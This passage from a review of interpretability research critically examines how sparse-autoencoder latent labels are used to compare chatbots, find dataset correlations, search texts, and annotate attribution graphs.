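Jiang and colleagues also looked for unknown differences between chatbots, for example between Grok-4 and nine other frontier models on 1,000 prompts. They relabelled the top latents instead of relying on the existing labels, and warned the summarising model about inaccurate labels, as described earlier. A judge model then checked every response for each proposed difference. A difference counted as valid if the judge found the trait in the target model's responses more than one percentage point more often than in any other model's.

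They compared the results with those of a language model that read the responses directly and listed differences, which they summarised or clustered. The table shows how many percentage points more common the judge found some traits to be in the target model. The last column gives the closest match from either baseline.

| Model | Trait | SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help | 46.3 | 46.1 |
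| GPT-OSS-120B | Puts information in tables | 38.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Has garbled special characters | 35.4 | Not found |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with a phrase like "Of course!" | 50.9 | 13.1 |

The baselines found the first two traits without any latents. For Gemini, the baseline described the trait more vaguely, as engaging and often reassuring opening remarks, and the judge found a much smaller gap. The baselines also found that GPT-OSS tends to add a "TL;DR" summary, which the SAE method missed. Overall, the judge accepted the SAE method's proposals more often than the baselines' when there were many models to compare, and about as often when there were two. The SAE method used about an eighth to a half as many tokens as the baselines to generate its proposals.

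How much the labels contributed to this success is unclear. Activations alone determine which latents to examine. The summariser is given documents as well as labels, so it can correct a bad label. The judge then tests the summariser's proposal rather than the label. Suppose a latent fires on exclamation marks but its label is about eager offers of help. If the target model does make more such offers, the judge will confirm the difference and nobody will notice that the label is wrong. Repeating the comparison with the old labels, or with marked documents and no labels, would show what the new labels contribute.

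The safeguards keep out many false claims, but a real difference may never reach the judge if a wrong label leads the summariser to disregard a latent.

The judge is also not fully independent, because Jiang and colleagues mostly use Gemini 2.5 Flash for labelling, summarising and judging. A second call to the same model can catch a one-off mistake in a summary, but not a misreading that the model makes every time. The threshold of one percentage point is low too. If a trait appears in a tenth of responses from each of two models, and each model gives 1,000 independent responses, chance alone will produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction more than a fifth of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 46 points, but one of the valid differences between LLaVA-Next and Vicuna is only 1.4 points.

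### Planted and natural correlations

To find surprising correlations, Jiang and colleagues measure how often two latents fire on the same documents, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of documents on which latent $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ is the share on which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire. The value is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. If two latents each fire on 20 of 1,000 documents and share ten of them, the value is 0.70.

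The researchers tested the method by adding ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones. The artificial texts combined Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, or conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The SAE method recovered these combinations. A language model that read the texts directly found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. In a larger test, where one text in 200 was artificial, the language model found the Croatian combination in two of ten batches and the baseball one in four.

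"Recovered" means a suitable pair was among the candidates. The researchers checked this by searching the labels for keywords. A latent counted as relevant to the Croatian texts if its label mentioned "Croatian", "Russian" or "Slavic". Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to notice the pair in the list, and might have concluded that the texts were in Russian. The test therefore shows that the labels are good enough to find a pattern one is already looking for, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

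Results were worse with Gemma 2 2B SAEs and labels from Neuronpedia. The SAE with 65,000 latents recovered some of the planted correlations, but with much more noise, and the one with 16,000 recovered none, probably because it often had no relevant latent. The language model, its size and the source of the labels all differed from those in the Llama experiment, so it's unclear how much the labels contributed to the worse results.

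Jiang and colleagues also examined internet comments and texts from the Pile. They relabelled both latents in each promising pair, had a judge decide which documents fitted each label, and recomputed the correlation from those decisions. The pairs generally remained correlated, while most of 100 randomly chosen pairs had low correlations. This is better evidence for the labels because the judge saw only the labels and documents. If the labels were unrelated to the latents, the selected pairs should have been no more correlated than the random ones.

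Even so, the labels may not describe the latents precisely. Latents that fire on the same documents get their new labels from similar text, so even vague labels would probably correlate. For instance, latents for questions and answers fired together with latents for software, because StackExchange posts often contain both. A label like "forum posts about code" would fit either kind well enough to pass.

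### Searching by label

Labels matter more in search. Jiang and colleagues match a query to labels, optionally have a language model choose and rank the relevant ones, and score each document by a weighted sum of the corresponding latents' activations. They tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each, about properties such as tone or reasoning style.

The table shows mean average precision, which is the measure Puri and colleagues use for purity, averaged over queries. The main competing method had a language model write phrases that might appear in a matching text, then used OpenAI's embeddings to search for similar texts.

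| Collection | Embeddings | SAE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The Pile | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Short stories | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The SAE did clearly better on three collections and worse on one. Combining the two rankings worked best on five of the six, so the latents must capture something the embeddings miss. These scores depend on a language model's judgement of which texts are relevant, and the researchers chose the settings for both methods on the same benchmark.

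The improvement after relabelling, mentioned earlier, is the clearest sign that the labels matter. The activations stayed the same, so the gain must have come from the labels.

Search results can be poor even when a label fits the query perfectly. For responses that repeat themselves, the best-matching label was "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop", and average precision was 0.53, compared with 0.13 for the embeddings. But average precision was only 0.11 for prompts that request a story, compared with 0.72 for the embeddings, even though the best-matching label was about users requesting creative writing. These are among the most extreme cases in either direction. The second label may be wrong, or the latent may not activate on many such prompts, and neither problem can be detected from the label's wording. The search also did badly when it relied on a single latent, which Jiang and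 colleagues attribute to labels being "fine-grained and imprecise". Spreading the weight over several latents helps.

### Two case studies

In one case study, Jiang and colleagues could confirm a finding without relying on any model's judgement. They looked for correlations in 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open chatbot. Latents about maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with latents about hope in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

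Tulu-3 used the phrase on new problems too, including some coding problems, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never did. The paper on Tulu also confirms that the model that generated the data was instructed to use this phrase. A language model that read the same data directly did not find the pattern. The labels were only roughly right, but that was enough for a person to find the phrase.

The other case study traced changes from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. About 70 pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the response, had become more correlated over time. Largely out of interest, the researchers chose a pair that linked role-play with "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". Relabelling changed the second latent's label to one about giving life to objects and settings. The researchers then generated 185 new role-play prompts, and a judge model confirmed that newer models personify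 objects more. The old label would have led them to test a different idea. They followed up only one of the roughly 70 pairs, so the success doesn't show how often such leads are right.

### Ready-made labels in a study of language-model judges

Many researchers look up existing labels. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, did this after selecting latents by statistics alone. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They recorded which latents were active just before the rating, then selected those that fired disproportionately on summaries experts had rated high or low.

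For Gemma, this produced 140 latents, 113 of which had labels on Neuronpedia. Thirty-six of the labels were about numbers or quantities, 21 about code or markup, six about greetings and 50 about subjects with no obvious connection to judging text. When Haldar and colleagues searched the labels for words related to the four criteria, they found matches for 13 per cent of the selected latents, counting a latent once for each criterion it served. Most matches were spurious, such as "code structure delimiters" for "structure". The study has no figure for randomly chosen latents, so it isn't clear whether 13 per cent is higher than chance.

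The latents themselves were informative. In seven of eight cases, a simple classifier that used their activations agreed with the experts better than the model's own rating did. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For coherence, alpha was 0.50 for Gemma's own ratings and 0.68 for the classifier. Discarding latents with irrelevant-looking labels would have lost most of this information.

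That doesn't prove the labels wrong. Haldar and colleagues point out that a label written from web text describes what a latent does in that text, which may differ from its role in this task. The labels about numbers may be right, because the model was about to write a number. For example, a latent that promotes the digit 3 could be a useful indicator of a mediocre summary.

A natural next step would be to relabel the latents on the judging prompts, but the explainer would need to see the whole summary. The standard method, which uses 32-token snippets, would probably fail because every activation comes from the end of the same prompt template and the snippets would look almost identical.

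### Ready-made labels in a study of narrative

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, found more useful information in existing labels. They searched three models and selected 4,435 latents whose average activation rose with how story-like a passage was. They sorted these latents by whether their activations correlated most with ratings of agency (characters who act and experience), event sequencing or world building. Neuronpedia had labels for all but one.

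Liu and colleagues checked whether the labels reflected these categories by training a classifier on the label text from two of the models and testing it on the third. Its macro-F1 was between 0.53 and 0.58, compared with 0.33 for chance. A language model without training on the task scored 0.47 to 0.50. The word "physical" appeared in 19 per cent of world-building labels and 2 or 3 per cent of the others. The labels therefore carry some information about these categories, even though nobody had the categories in mind when writing them.

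But many labels were about grammar or punctuation, and three Gemma latents with nearly identical labels about the ends of sentences fell into three different categories. These labels could still be accurate, since a latent for full stops will fire more often in stories if stories have shorter sentences. The categories are also rough, because each latent was assigned to whichever of three related ratings it tracked best, even if the difference was tiny. This limits how well any label could predict the category.

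Liu and colleagues also removed each group of latents while the model wrote stories, and they see the results as further support for the labels. In Llama, removing the agency latents lowered the agency rating by 2.4 points on a five-point scale. It also lowered the event-sequencing rating by 2.0 points, more than the 1.6 points from removing the event latents. These results are evidence about the categories but not the labels, because the researchers formed the groups from activations and would have got the same results whatever the labels were.

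### Labelling by hand in attribution graphs

To explain a particular answer, researchers often label the relevant parts of the model by hand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for producing such explanations in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units resemble SAE latents but can contribute to the outputs of several layers. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active unit affects other units and the next token. The graph often has hundreds of nodes even after they remove the less important parts, so researchers group similar units and name the groups.

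In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The named groups in the graph for this prompt include one for being inside an acronym and one called "say DAG". A person naming these groups can see the prompt, the neighbouring nodes and the tokens that each unit promotes, so the name can describe what the unit does in this case. Ameisen and colleagues then change units' activations and check whether the rest of the model responds as expected from the graph. It generally does, with some deviations. The ready-made labels above lacked this combination of context and intervention, but annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

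In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the annotation for between 3 and 61 cents per graph. GPT-5 mini labels each unit using five activating examples and the tokens the unit promotes or suppresses, then groups the labels while also seeing the prompt. The researchers used two tests to compare its groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In the first, a model was given a description of a group and had to pick which of ten units belonged to that group. In the second, it had to use the description to pick which five of ten snippets activate the group's units.

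| Groups | Finding the unit | Finding the snippets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential units | 81% | 82% |
| Random | 22% | 55% |

The first test favours the automated groups. A language model wrote the descriptions of all the groups, including those that people had made, and the candidates were also machine-written labels. Groups that a model formed from such labels should be easy for another model to recognise. In the second test, which uses real text, the difference disappears. Neither test evaluates the names that people gave their groups. The human groups can't be treated as the correct answer either, since *ADAG* (2026) notes that it is unclear in advance what makes a good group.

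Patel and colleagues also used 100 questions with a known intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify Texas. The automated method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activation made it more likely. GPT-5 mini had access to the question and could surely infer the intermediate step, which may have biased it towards finding "Texas". Suppressing or doubling the group helps check for this bias, because a group with the right name but the wrong units should have less effect.

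*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) swaps one concept for another by suppressing and amplifying labelled units, then compares the effect with that of changing other units with the same total influence. This is a stricter control, because changing any group of influential units could well have some effect.

The automated labels did worse on arithmetic, where they were too coarse to show the known steps of the calculation. Patel and colleagues also tried the method on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia. A language model picked ten of the resulting graphs, and the researchers found two of those interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Groups about rivers were active although the prompt never mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the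 Flathead River". That continuation supports the label, but people reviewed only ten of the graphs, so the example doesn't show how often the labels in the other 990 would mislead.
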